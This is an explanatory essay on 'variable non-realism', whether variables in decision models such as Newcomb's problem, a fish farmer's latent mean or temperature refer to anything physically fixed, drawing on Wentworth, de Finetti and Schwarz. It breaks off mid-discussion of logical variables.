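# Variable non-realism: do the variables in a decision problem refer to anything real?

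## What variables are, and how Newcomb's problem uses them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose without knowing how things will turn out. Decision theorists describe a choice with a small model made up of a few variables (quantities that can take different values) and the probabilities or causal arrows that connect them. The model for Newcomb's problem is among the most disputed. In this thought experiment, a reliable predictor guesses what a person will choose, then puts money in a box or leaves it empty based on that guess. Anyone who draws this model as a diagram will label one of the nodes "my choice", which raises the question of what that node refers to in the world.

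The choice node in Newcomb's problem might refer to a hand reaching for one box or two. It might also refer to something earlier in the causal chain. The LessWrong essay *Decision theory* considers models in which the node is the agent's "innards", the physical circuitry between what the agent senses and what it does. The node is more abstract still in functional decision theory (FDT), where an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. Or the node may be useful without referring to anything definite.

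Variable non-realism is the view that a high-level variable, one that groups or summarises many detailed physical states, can be meaningful and useful even if it doesn't correspond to a real entity and physical facts don't fix its value. The opposing view, variable realism, is that a good variable refers to something in the world whose value does not depend on our model.

### Variables, graphs and interventions

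In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a variable is a function that can take different values. The inputs to these functions are possible worlds. For example, suppose Suzy may or may not throw a stone at a window. The variable S is 1 in worlds where she throws it and 0 in worlds where she does not, and W is 1 in worlds where the window breaks and 0 in worlds where it stays whole.

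In that definition, a "world" is a complete specification of a causal model, including a value for every variable, rather than a complete physical state of the universe. If the inputs were complete physical states, the physical world would automatically fix every variable, since its value could be read off the state. Because the inputs only specify a model, the definition leaves open whether anything outside the model settles the value. Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* sets out the usual reading, on which the values of the nodes stand for possible events in the world. That reading is an addition to the mathematics, and a non-realist declines to make it for every variable.

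A causal graph shows which variables directly influence which others, with an arrow from cause to effect. In the encyclopedia's example of a gas grill, the knob and the gas connection determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks any meat on the grill. With the gas connected, the igniter pressed, the meat on and the knob at 3 (high), the equations give a flame of 3 and meat that is well done. An arrow means "direct cause" only relative to the variables in the graph. If we add a variable between the knob and the gas level, such as one for a valve, the knob is no longer a direct cause of the gas level, even though the grill itself hasn't changed.

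An intervention sets a variable from outside the model and cuts the links from its usual causes. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low flame with a match. To represent this, the modeller replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and leaves the other equations unchanged. The meat now comes out rare, but the knob is still at 3. A cook who noticed a low flame would suspect that someone had turned the knob down, but a cook who made the flame low by hand learns nothing about the knob. Much of the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about whether a person making a choice is like the cook who notices the flame or the cook who sets it.

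A latent variable is one that nobody observes directly and that has to be inferred from others. The same entry gives an example. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect by introspection. It makes her likely to eat a banana on the way to work and also gives her migraines. She has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days the chance of a banana is 90% and so is the chance of a migraine; on other days each is 10%. Bananas do not cause the migraines, but the probability of a migraine is about 65% given that she eats a banana and about 12% given that she does not. If an intervention determines whether she eats the banana, the probability is 26% either way. The deficiency is real, and a blood test could detect it. A variable can be latent whether or not it refers to anything real, because the term only describes how people find out about it.

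### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick brought it to philosophers. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asks the reader to imagine a being in whose power to predict choices the reader has enormous confidence. There are two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). If the being predicted one-boxing, it put the million in; if it predicted two-boxing, it left the opaque box empty. It has already made its prediction, and the agent knows all of this. The payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lays them out, are:

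| | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Now suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. There are two ways to do the sum.

One way uses the probability of each prediction *given* the act. An agent who takes one box has a 99% chance of having faced a full one:

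0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

An agent who takes both has a 99% chance of having faced an empty one:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

One-boxing is ahead by $979,000.

The other way holds the content of the opaque box fixed, on the grounds that nothing the agent does now can alter it. If the box is full, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Let q be the agent's probability that the box is full, before treating the choice as evidence. Then one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* adds a friend who has looked into the opaque box but is not allowed to say what is there. Whatever the friend saw, they would want the agent to take both boxes.

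Evidential decision theory (EDT) weighs outcomes by their probability conditional on the act, which gives the figure of $990,000. It picks the act that would be the best news about the outcome, so here it favours one-boxing. Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act whose causal effects the agent expects to be best. In a causal graph, this amounts to treating the act as an intervention. CDT favours two-boxing because of the constant $1,000 advantage.

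The predictor does not have to be anything like 99% accurate for the two rules to part. Write p for its accuracy. EDT favours one-boxing whenever

p × 1,000,000 > p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000,

which simplifies to 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. A predictor that is right slightly more than 5,005 times in 10,000 is enough, and a coin would manage about 5,000. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* puts the same payoffs into a prisoner's dilemma between near-duplicates, where each player's choice serves as the prediction of the other's, and finds that the correlation barely has to beat chance. If people are even faintly informative about one another, problems with this structure may be fairly common, and the superhuman predictor is just there to make the conflict vivid.

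One-boxers usually point out that they end up rich. Two-boxers usually answer that the game rewards irrationality and that, by the time of choosing, taking the extra $1,000 is still the better act. Yudkowsky, in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, rejects this answer because the predictor rewards a choice whatever the reasoning behind it. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the wiki article *Newcomb's problem*.

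Most people's intuitions favour CDT in the case of Cheryl's bananas. Suppose a banana is worth 1 unit to her and a migraine −20. By conditional expectation, the expected utility is about −12 for eating the banana and about −2.4 for skipping it, so EDT in its simplest form recommends giving up bananas. By intervention, the values are −4.2 and −5.2, so CDT recommends eating it. But the entry on causal models points out that if Cheryl *knows* she is intervening, she should no longer believe that the deficiency is causing her to eat the banana today. The correlation then disappears from her beliefs, and EDT also recommends eating. The entry concludes that causal models help clarify the dispute, not that they prove CDT right.

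A theorem from decision analysis raises the same difficulty. Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, separate decision variables, which describe the agent's alternatives, from chance variables, which describe what happens. They call a chance variable unresponsive to a decision if, in every possible state of the world, it takes the same value whatever the agent picks, and they prove that an unresponsive variable is probabilistically independent of the decision. In Newcomb's problem, the content of the opaque box seems clearly unresponsive, so the choice should carry no information about it, yet the problem stipulates that the choice is excellent evidence. Either the content does respond to the decision in some sense, or the "choice" that the predictor tracks is not a decision variable of the kind in the theorem, but an ordinary event with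 causes of its own. The mathematics doesn't settle which, because the answer depends on what "my choice" refers to.

### Fixed, coupled, and naming something

Three different claims about a variable tend to get run together when people call it "real".

A variable may be *fixed* by the physical world, so that anyone who knew the complete physical state would be certain of its value. It may be *coupled* to the physical world, so that physical observations give information about it and it helps predict them. And it may *name an entity*, meaning that it refers to something that exists.

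Even in ordinary cases, a variable can have some of these properties without the others. The average number of children per household in a town is fixed once someone defines "household", but if the average is 1.7, no household has that many children. The number of leaves on a particular oak at noon on a day a thousand years ago is also fixed, but it is useless because hardly anything observable today bears on it. Wentworth argues in *Variables Don’t Represent The Physical World (And That’s OK)* that coupling can also occur without fixing, and gives temperature and the average weight of farmed fish as examples.

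The non-realist insists that variables be coupled to observations, because a variable would be idle if no observation bore on it and it bore on no observation. But the non-realist does not also require a good high-level variable to be fixed or to name an entity. Many variables may still meet both requirements. Whether the opaque box contains banknotes, for instance, is a plainly physical question.

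In Newcomb's problem, the $990,000 expected value of one-boxing depends on the payoffs and the 99% correlation between choice and prediction. It is the same whether "my choice" stands for a hand, a brain state or nothing in particular. The causal calculation also requires the modeller to say where the intervention happens and which arrows it cuts, which is hard to do without taking a view on what the "my choice" node represents. This seems at first to favour realism, or at least to raise a problem that non-realists must solve if they want to use causal models.

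The non-realist about variables takes the physical state for granted and asks whether it settles the value of every variable in a model. This differs from scepticism about an external world, which doubts that there are boxes or that anyone could know there are. Philosophers are often realists about some things and not others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism* (2002) explains, someone can be a realist about tables and the moon and a non-realist about moral or aesthetic value. The entry splits realism into the claim that certain things exist and the claim that what they are like doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and a non-realist may reject either one. Hartry Field, for instance, denies that numbers exist and holds that "7 is prime" is strictly false. He still explains why arithmetic is useful, which is that it makes conclusions about the physical world easier to derive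 but adds no new ones.

Variable non-realism is a claim about what the terms in a model refer to, so it is separate from the view that no decision theory is correct, which is about how agents ought to choose. A two-boxer could think that "the prediction" refers to no definite entity and still hold that agents should maximise causal expected utility. Conversely, someone could be a realist about every variable in the diagram and think that no fact settles whether causal or evidential decision theory is correct.

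### The label and its neighbours

"Variable non-realism" is a descriptive label rather than the name of an established school, and no author appears to use the phrase. The closest published view is "counterfactual nonrealism", which Taylor describes in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* as the view that there is no fact of the matter about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. This view is narrower, since someone could accept it and still think that every variable has a definite physical value in the actual world.

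Other writers question the status of variables without discussing Newcomb's problem. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, builds on Peter Spirtes's result that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well, which suggests that no set is the "correct" one. *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* (2026) argues that defining the variables requires a judgement before causal inference begins, and that the formalism cannot check this judgement. One of its examples, from the epidemiologist Hernán, is that asking whether obesity causes death makes no sense until we specify which intervention on obesity we mean. A realist can accept both arguments, because they concern only the choice *among* variables. Different sets of variables could all refer to something real, just as two accurate maps can divide a city into different districts.

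Coyne (2020), in *What's the use of variables?*, holds that even the length and width of a city block don't exist apart from some practical purpose for which people measure them. This is a stronger claim than variable non-realism needs. Wentworth comes closest to the view as defined here, claiming that someone who knew the exact state of the universe would still be uncertain about some of the variables people use every day. That claim is more limited than Coyne's and easier to test.

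## Variables that no physical fact settles

Wentworth gives three examples in *Variables Don’t Represent The Physical World (And That’s OK)* to show that complete physical knowledge would leave some everyday variables uncertain. In the simplest, a fish farmer trying out a new feed has one tank of 100 fish, weighs them all, and models the weights as independent draws from a single probability distribution. The farmer wants to know the mean of that distribution, which is a latent variable. Weighing all the fish gives their exact average weight, but the average of a set of draws usually differs from the mean of the distribution behind them, just as 100 rolls of a fair die rarely average exactly 3.5.

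### What the farmer still doesn't know

Wentworth gives no figures beyond the 100 fish, so suppose the farmer knows that the distribution is normal (bell-shaped) with a standard deviation of 50 g. Suppose also that the farmer starts with a flat prior, which treats every value of the mean, m, as equally plausible before the weighing. Bayes' rule multiplies together the probabilities of the 100 observed weights, each worked out as if the mean were m. If the fish weigh w on average, the result is proportional to

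exp(−100(m − w)² / (2 × 50²)).

This is a normal curve centred on w with a standard deviation of 50/√100 = 5 g. If the fish average 800 g, the farmer should be about 95% sure that m is between 790 g and 810 g.

Normally the farmer would weigh more fish, but there are no more in the tank. Wentworth argues that a second tank wouldn't help, because the farmer can't control conditions well enough to believe that its fish come from the same distribution. The farmer might learn something from detailed measurements and simulations of the tank, but those would belong to a different model, possibly with a different mean. A commenter on the post sees the same issue in social science, where some researchers drop confidence intervals once they have data on an entire population. The commenter thinks the intervals still make sense, because even with data on everyone, researchers don't know exactly what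 process generated the population.

The mean m is still connected to the physical world. Each fish the farmer weighs changes their beliefs about m, and those beliefs help predict the weights of other fish. After weighing 99 fish, the farmer can predict the weight of the last one with a standard deviation of about 50.3 g. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from variation between fish, and the rest comes from uncertainty about m.

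This differs from ordinary ignorance. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth explains why people in a deterministic world would still need probabilities. Someone with only their eyes and a ruler can't distinguish two billiard ball positions a nanometre apart, and each collision roughly doubles the error. A complete physical description would remove that uncertainty, but not the farmer's 5 g if whoever had the description still used the farmer's model. They might have no reason to use it, and Wentworth concedes in the comments that someone with perfect knowledge of the weights might not need a distribution at all.

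### Temperature and borderline trees

Wentworth's second example is that temperature works mathematically like the farmer's m, although people often describe it as the average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules. The Boltzmann distribution gives the probabilities of different particle velocities at a given temperature T. In an ideal gas, each of the three components of a particle's velocity is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance proportional to T.

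A gas of N particles therefore supplies 3N draws. For a normal distribution with mean zero, the square of a draw divided by its expected value has mean 1 and variance 2. The average of 3N such numbers has mean 1 and variance 2/(3N), so an estimate of T based on them has a relative uncertainty of about

√(2/(3N)).

Even after someone has measured every particle's velocity exactly, Bayes' rule leaves some uncertainty about the temperature. When the number of particles is large, that uncertainty is about the same for any reasonable prior. With 10 particles, it is about 26% of the temperature. With 10²² particles, which is less than a litre of air, the fraction is 8 × 10⁻¹², or between two and three billionths of a degree at room temperature. No ordinary thermometer could detect this uncertainty, and it has nothing to do with quantum mechanics. If Wentworth is right, temperature is not quite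 fixed, even though it is among the most precisely measurable variables in everyday use.

Wentworth's third example is sorting things into clusters, such as trees, apples and pencils. Some objects fall on the boundary between clusters, and the mean of a cluster depends on which cluster they are put in. Suppose 90 plants are clearly trees and average 12 m in height, while 10 large shrubs average 3 m and could count either way. The mean height of the trees is 12 m without the shrubs and 11.1 m with them, and measuring the shrubs more carefully won't settle which mean is right.

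Wentworth says that this uncertainty would remain even with infinitely many data points, but the data would resolve part of it once a statistician had committed to a specific model. If the model had three groups that each follow a different normal distribution, for example, unlimited data would determine the mean of every group, though some individual objects would remain impossible to assign. Data cannot determine whether to use that model or another that draws the groups differently, so the uncertainty about trees comes mostly from the choice of model. The farmer is still uncertain after choosing a model.

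The cluster example is also easier for a realist to accept. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says that questions about the average fish can have well-defined answers without a sharp line around the category. A whale is at the edge of the fish cluster but also belongs with the mammals. Grouping it with fish is more useful for studying body shape, and grouping it with mammals is more useful for studying genomes or metabolism. A realist can say that both groupings reflect real similarities, so the fish farmer and gas examples are better evidence that physical facts can fail to settle a good variable.

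### Facts about imagined worlds

If no physical fact determines the value of m, something else might. Wentworth discusses this possibility in a comment on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a post by Wentworth and David Lorell. The post is mainly about human values, but it begins with a more general example, in which a television shows a computer-generated video of an invented object called a "squirgle". There is no squirgle anywhere, only lights on a screen. Yet viewers can predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there later, and can discover a scratch they had missed. Someone who refused to use the concept would find the images much harder to predict.

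A reader asked whether the post meant that values correspond to something physical, to something in another "territory" such as mathematics or the Harry Potter stories, or to nothing beyond their usefulness in prediction. Wentworth restated the options in terms of what would remove all uncertainty about a variable:

| What would settle the variable | Example |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the physical world | The average weight of the 100 fish |
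| Perfect knowledge of some other world, possibly an imagined one | Whether the squirgle has a scratch |
| Nothing, even in principle | The mean m in the farmer's model |

The examples in the table are illustrations and don't come from a list of Wentworth's. Wentworth thinks most latent variables people use are not fully settled by the physical world, and gives the temperature of an ideal gas as the standard example.

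Wentworth claims that any latent variable can be read as a fact about a fictional world. For example, an imaginary computer program could store a number called "temperature" and use it to generate random particle velocities. The temperature has an exact value in that program, and anyone who could look at the code would know it. The real gas corresponds to the television screen, and T corresponds to the squirgle.

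This always works because a probability model with a latent variable already describes such a program, which draws a value for the latent variable and then draws the observations given that value. This reading explains why it makes sense to talk about the true value of T, to be wrong about it, or to say that it has changed. But it doesn't determine the value. One run of the farmer's imagined program could start with m = 798 g and another with m = 803 g, both could produce exactly the 100 weights in the tank, and nothing about the tank makes either run the right one.

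Some fictions may not count as territories. The reader who raised the three options was inclined to accept the established Harry Potter universe, but was less sure about one that someone had just made up, barely remembered and kept revising. The farmer's model is somewhere in between, because it has precise rules but no author has written down the value of m.

### De Finetti's theorem

A theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s gives a reason to treat the fictional reading as more than a way of talking. It shows how reasoning about a hidden parameter can follow from beliefs that don't involve one.

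A person's beliefs about a series of coin tosses are *exchangeable* if they assign the same probability to any two sequences with the same numbers of heads and tails, such as HHTHTTHT and THHHTTHT. This is weaker than treating the tosses as independent, since a person with exchangeable beliefs can learn from early tosses about later ones.

De Finetti proved that if the beliefs cover an infinite sequence and are exchangeable, then there is exactly one probability distribution F over numbers θ between 0 and 1 such that, for any n tosses with h heads,

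P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dF(θ).

The expression θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ is the probability of those results if the coin has a fixed chance θ of landing heads and the tosses are independent. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of θ. A person with exchangeable beliefs must therefore reason as if the coin had an unknown bias, whether or not they believe it has one.

For example, let F be uniform, so that every θ is equally likely. The formula gives HHT a probability of 1/12 and HHTH a probability of 1/20. Someone who has seen HHT should therefore give heads on the next toss a probability of (1/20)/(1/12) = 3/5, up from 1/2 before any tosses. Every number in this calculation is a probability of toss outcomes, even though the person appears to be learning about θ.

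Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, sketches why this is true. Suppose we know the total number of heads in a long sequence of tosses, and consider only the first few. Because order doesn't matter, these tosses are like balls drawn from an urn without replacement. If the urn is huge, removing a few balls hardly changes the mixture, so the draws are almost independent. As the sequence grows without limit, the draws become exactly independent, and the overall share of heads becomes θ.

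The result can fail for a small urn. Suppose an urn holds one white ball and one black ball, and both are drawn. The two possible orders each have probability 1/2, so the beliefs are exchangeable, but two whites or two blacks are impossible. If θ is the hidden chance of white, two whites have probability zero only if the average of θ² is zero, which requires θ to be 0 for certain. Two blacks have probability zero only if the average of (1 − θ)² is zero, which requires θ to be 1 for certain. No distribution F can meet both requirements. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, credit the example to the statistician Persi Diaconis. The result fails here because a hidden bias can only make a second white more likely after a first, or leave its probability unchanged, whereas in this urn the first white rules out a second.

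*Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, by Diaconis and David Freedman, limits the size of the error in the finite case. Take the first k observations of an exchangeable sequence of length n. If each observation has c possible values, some hidden-parameter model comes within 2ck/n of the true probabilities. Another limit, k(k − 1)/n, holds for any number of values. Distance here means twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any event. For 10 tosses out of 1,000, the first formula gives 2 × 2 × 10/1,000 = 0.04, so no event's probability is off by more than two percentage points. For the two-ball urn, the second formula gives 2 × 1/2 = 1. The best hidden-parameter model gives each of the four possible results a probability of 1/4, and its distance from the true probabilities is exactly 1.

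The infinite case raises a difficulty for non-realists. In an infinite sequence, the share of heads converges to θ, so anyone who saw every toss would know θ. θ is left unsettled only if the number of tosses is finite, which is also when the exact theorem can fail. Schwarz's version of the proof suggests a solution, although he does not present it as one. It requires only that a person's beliefs set no upper limit on how long the sequence might be. The actual sequence can then stop after 100 tosses, with θ still unsettled, while the person's beliefs satisfy the theorem exactly.

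The theorem also doesn't provide a value of m, or even the variable m. A more general version covers quantities such as weights, but its hidden parameter is an entire probability distribution. The farmer's assumptions that this distribution is normal and has a spread of 50 g have to come from outside the theorem.

### How literally to take "as if"

De Finetti summed up his view in 1974 as "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" (quoted in *Probability Does Not Exist Part III*). In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter concludes from the theorem that people should often act as if objective chances existed, though they probably don't exist outside quantum physics. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, objects that this makes de Finetti sound as if he rejected probability itself, when he denied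 only that it is an objective property of the world.

Costa's distinction matters for variable non-realism. In the coin example, the hidden bias θ that the person's beliefs are supposedly about may be a useful fiction, but their degrees of belief about tosses are not.

Another statistician, Andrew Gelman, thinks Spiegelhalter is wrong to single out probability. In *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), he argues that straight lines and angles are just as fictitious, since the angles of a triangle drawn on the curved Earth won't add up to exactly 180 degrees. In that sense, nearly every quantity in science is fictitious, so the label tells us little about m. Wentworth's test distinguishes m from these angles. Once someone has said what counts as a corner, the physical facts fix the angle between two lines on the ground as well as they fix anything, but they don't fix m even after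 the farmer has specified the whole model.

Schwarz wants to keep more of ordinary scientific talk than de Finetti did. If chance is only shorthand for symmetrical beliefs, radium-227 seems to have no half-life, or a different one for each person. So he lets statements about chance be true or false relative to both a complete history of the world and a specification of the chances. This resembles Wentworth's imagined program, which contains both the velocities and the temperature that generated them. On this account, it is false that the half-life would change if people's beliefs about it did. Philosophers call this kind of position quasi-realism because it allows realist-sounding statements without the usual metaphysics.

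### Where the last five grams come from

A commenter on *Variables Don’t Represent The Physical World (And That’s OK)* replies to Wentworth that the extra information about m comes from people's choices about how to summarise detailed facts. On this view, the leftover uncertainty isn't in the world, because reality contains no hidden extra information about m.

Suppose a second farmer has the same fish, which average 800 g, but began with the belief that m was about 780 g, give or take 5 g. Bayes' rule gives this prior and the data equal weight, so the second farmer estimates m at 790 g with a standard deviation of about 3.5 g, while the first estimates it at 800 g with a standard deviation of 5 g. The farmers agree about every fish but disagree about m, and there is no more data to make their estimates converge.

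Schwarz worries about a similar case, in which two scientists see the same evidence but one puts the half-life of radium-227 at 42 seconds and the other at 42 years. He suggests that the second scientist must have started from an irrational prior. That is plausible for radium, where the evidence is plentiful, but it is much less plausible that rationality alone determines whether to start with a flat prior or a mild hunch about fish.

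Non-realists can accept that the uncertainty comes from modelling, which explains why m isn't fixed. But this account undercuts one way of putting Wentworth's conclusion, that a being who knew everything physical would still be missing a fact. More accurately, such a being would know every fact about the tank and could still adopt a model in which m has no certain value.

Another commenter points out that physical facts do fix the variables in some alternative models of the fish and the gas, although these models are less convenient to use. The farmer could replace m with the average weight of the 100 fish. For a gas, *The Telephone Theorem* identifies energy, the number of molecules and the volume as the information that matters for long-term predictions, and the physical state fixes all three. Wentworth agrees that the average energy of the particles is a sufficient statistic for temperature,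 meaning that it contains all the information about temperature that can be learned from the particles, but he denies that it is the temperature.

He is right about the farmer's model. If m were the average of the 100 fish weights, anyone who knew m and 99 of the weights could calculate the last one exactly. In the model, that person would still be uncertain about the last weight by 50 g. So replacing m with the average changes the model's predictions.

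The farmer could still do without m by predicting directly from the observed weights. After 99 fish, the farmer would expect the next weight to be near the average so far, with a standard deviation of 50.3 g. These predictions are the same as those made using m. Unfixed variables therefore seem dispensable in principle, and Wentworth's argument shows only that people can use them successfully.

In practice, doing without such variables can be impractical. Schwarz notes that 50 coin tosses have 2⁵⁰ possible results, more than a quadrillion, so storing a probability for each would be hopeless. Storing a suitable distribution over θ takes two numbers, and each new toss adds 1 to one of them. He conjectures that human brains do something similar, which would explain why hidden chances seem so real. Compact replacements for a latent variable are also less common than the fish example suggests.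 In the AXRP interview, Wentworth cites a theorem by Koopman, Pitman and Darmois that only a special family of distributions, including the normal and Boltzmann distributions, allows a summary that stays the same size however much data comes in. Outside that family, replacing a latent variable may require the whole list of observations.

Schwarz also doubts that rational beliefs must be exchangeable. After sixteen tosses that alternate between heads and tails, many people would expect the pattern to continue, but someone with exchangeable beliefs must ignore it. If the fish in the tank got steadily heavier in the order the farmer caught them, ignoring the order would be a mistake. De Finetti's theorem shows what follows from a symmetry in people's beliefs, but they still have to decide whether the symmetry suits the case.

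### Looking for a physical parameter

A realist may answer that m and θ name something physical that Wentworth has overlooked. One candidate for θ is the share of heads in all the tosses that ever happen. That share is fixed, but it has the same defect as the average weight of the fish. If θ is the share of heads in 100 tosses and equals 0.5, then 50 heads in the first 50 tosses guarantee 50 tails in the rest. This dependence, which also appeared in the two-ball urn, contradicts the model's assumption that the tosses are independent once θ is known. Schwarz says that the philosopher David Lewis's "best system" account, on which chances belong to the theory that best summarises the world's whole history, breaks the same assumption.

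An infinite frequency would avoid this, but most coins are tossed relatively few times. Schwarz doubts that there is any fact about how a coin would land if someone tossed it forever. Spiegelhalter likewise regards the statistician Ronald Fisher's hypothetical infinite population as a thought experiment. The essay *probability is a thought experiment* accepts that conclusion and treats a roulette wheel's 18/38 chance of landing on red as shorthand for a long sequence of *imagined* spins. A realist who appeals to infinite frequencies therefore relies on something close to Wentworth's fictional worlds.

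The other main candidate is a propensity, a physical tendency to produce certain results. Wentworth's argument leaves a gap here, because weighing 100 fish reveals far less than the complete physical state, which includes the water, the feed and the genes of every fish. If the tank had a tendency to produce fish with a mean weight of m, a full description might include it. Wentworth's answer is that using such facts means changing models, but this will seem inadequate to anyone who thinks the original model was already about that tendency.

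If the world is deterministic, there is a better answer, though Wentworth doesn't give it. The complete state of the tank at an earlier time, along with everything that affects it, would determine exactly what each fish will weigh. Each fish's only tendency would be to reach that weight, and nothing in the description would have a spread of 50 g around m. If physics is fundamentally chancy, the realist is in a stronger position, because chances could be part of the physical state. Schwarz raises a different problem for that view, using the example of a god who turns a dial to set a coin's chance of heads and then separately chooses how every toss will land. Any setting strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with any results, so it is hard to see why the results should be evidence about the dial. This doesn't show that there are no fundamental chances, but it leaves realists to explain a connection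 that de Finetti's account gets from the mathematics.

Spiegelhalter makes an exception for a few systems that are complex, repeatable and stable in the long run, such as roulette wheels and large collections of gas molecules. He thinks it may be reasonable to speak of "the" probability in these cases. Wentworth uses gases as an example, so temperature is a harder case for non-realism than the fish.

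It is harder still because physicists don't all define temperature as Wentworth does. Some teaching materials use his definition, such as *Part 1* of a set of course notes on statistical mechanics, which treats temperature as the parameter of the distribution and has students watch their estimates fluctuate when there are few particles. But *Effective temperature for finite systems* (2009) constructs a temperature from how long a system spends in each of its states. On that definition, temperature is a property of the system itself, and anyone who knew its full history could calculate it.

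Many textbooks instead start from entropy, which measures how many microscopic states are available to a system, and define 1/T as the rate at which entropy rises with energy. For an isolated gas of known volume, T is then a function of the total energy E, which the physical state fixes, and Wentworth's uncertainty of one part in 10¹¹ disappears. His argument applies to the T in the Boltzmann model, but not to everything physicists call temperature.

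But the entropy definition requires its own choice. Physicists can count the states at energy E, or all the states with energy up to E. With k for Boltzmann's constant, the first count gives an ideal gas of N particles a temperature of 2E/(k(3N − 2)) and the second gives 2E/(3Nk). The two temperatures differ by about 7 parts in 10²³ for 10²² particles, but by a factor of three for a single particle. The physical state fixes both numbers, but it doesn't determine which is the temperature.

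## What the choice and the prediction stand for in Newcomb's problem

Like "temperature", the word "choice" in Newcomb's problem could refer to several things, most of them physical, and the physical state doesn't determine which of them belongs in the model. The candidate temperatures of a litre of air are almost identical, but in Newcomb's problem the meaning of "choice" affects which boxes the agent takes.

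### What each variable could name

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) gives the events specific times, which makes it easier to tell apart the things that the choice and the prediction could stand for. The predictor examines the agent's state of mind at 7:00 and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at 7:30. The agent chooses at 8:00.

The prediction could be a line in the predictor's notebook, a number in a computer's memory or the banknotes themselves. All of these exist by 7:30, and the physical state fixes them. But if the predictor works by running a simulation of the agent, "the prediction" might instead refer to what the simulated agent does, which resembles a choice much more than a notebook entry does.

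"The choice" most naturally refers to the agent's hand reaching out at 8:00, or to the event in the brain shortly before, when the agent makes up their mind. Once someone says which they mean, the physical state fixes it. Some philosophers date the choice much earlier. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, reports Wolfgang Spohn's view that the decision comes before the prediction even if the agent hasn't yet thought about the question, because deliberation only reveals a view the agent already had. Neal rejects this because people can reconsider a view and reach a different one.

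If Spohn is right, the choice is really the agent's disposition, which is whatever about them at 7:00 makes them likely to take one box or two. The arrangement of the agent's neurons at 7:00 is a physical fact, but whether it amounts to a one-boxing disposition is less clear, because that depends on what the agent would do an hour later, which depends on what happens in between. Someone who would take one box after a quiet hour and two after an irritating one is a borderline case, like a large shrub that might or might not count as a tree.

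A policy lists what the agent would do for each thing they might observe. In the standard problem, the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so the policy has one entry and is easy to confuse with the act. In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to take one box *on seeing the million there*. The policy now has an entry for a full box and an entry for an empty one, but the agent will act on only one of them, so the other doesn't refer to any event. If the agent is a computer program, someone could find that other entry by reading the code, but for a person it depends on what they would have done if they had seen the box in the other state.

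The output of my algorithm has no date and isn't an event, just as 678 × 987 is 669,186 at both 7:00 and 8:00. It also fits awkwardly with the test that anyone who knew the complete physical state would be certain of it. Someone with unlimited powers of calculation would be certain of any program's output from reading the program, without knowing any physics. With ordinary powers, they could know the position of every atom in a calculator and still not know what it was about to display. A separate difficulty is that the physical state may not determine which algorithm a brain is running.

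### A common cause

The most conventional model has an arrow from the disposition to the choice and another from the disposition to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the box, and the contents and the choice together determine the payoff. There is no arrow between the choice and the prediction. They match because they have a common cause, just as Cheryl's potassium deficiency causes both her banana eating and her migraines.

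An agent could use this graph in three ways. They could treat the choice as evidence, reasoning from it back to the disposition and then forward to the prediction, which favours taking one box. They could intervene on the choice, which cuts the arrow from the disposition and so favours taking both boxes. Or they could intervene on the disposition. This leaves the arrows out of the disposition intact, so both the choice and the prediction change, and taking one box is again better.

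So one graph with one set of probabilities yields both answers. The two interventions correspond to different physical procedures: setting the choice is like seizing someone's wrist at 8:00, while setting the disposition is like training them before 7:00. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that a causal model needs someone to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. The word "choice" alone does not specify how to do either.

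### A logical variable

Yudkowsky argues that the common-cause model goes wrong for anyone who can't do unlimited arithmetic. Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. Someone has inspected both, transistor by transistor, but hasn't worked out the answer. They know only that it is 669,186 or 669,168, and give each a probability of 50%.

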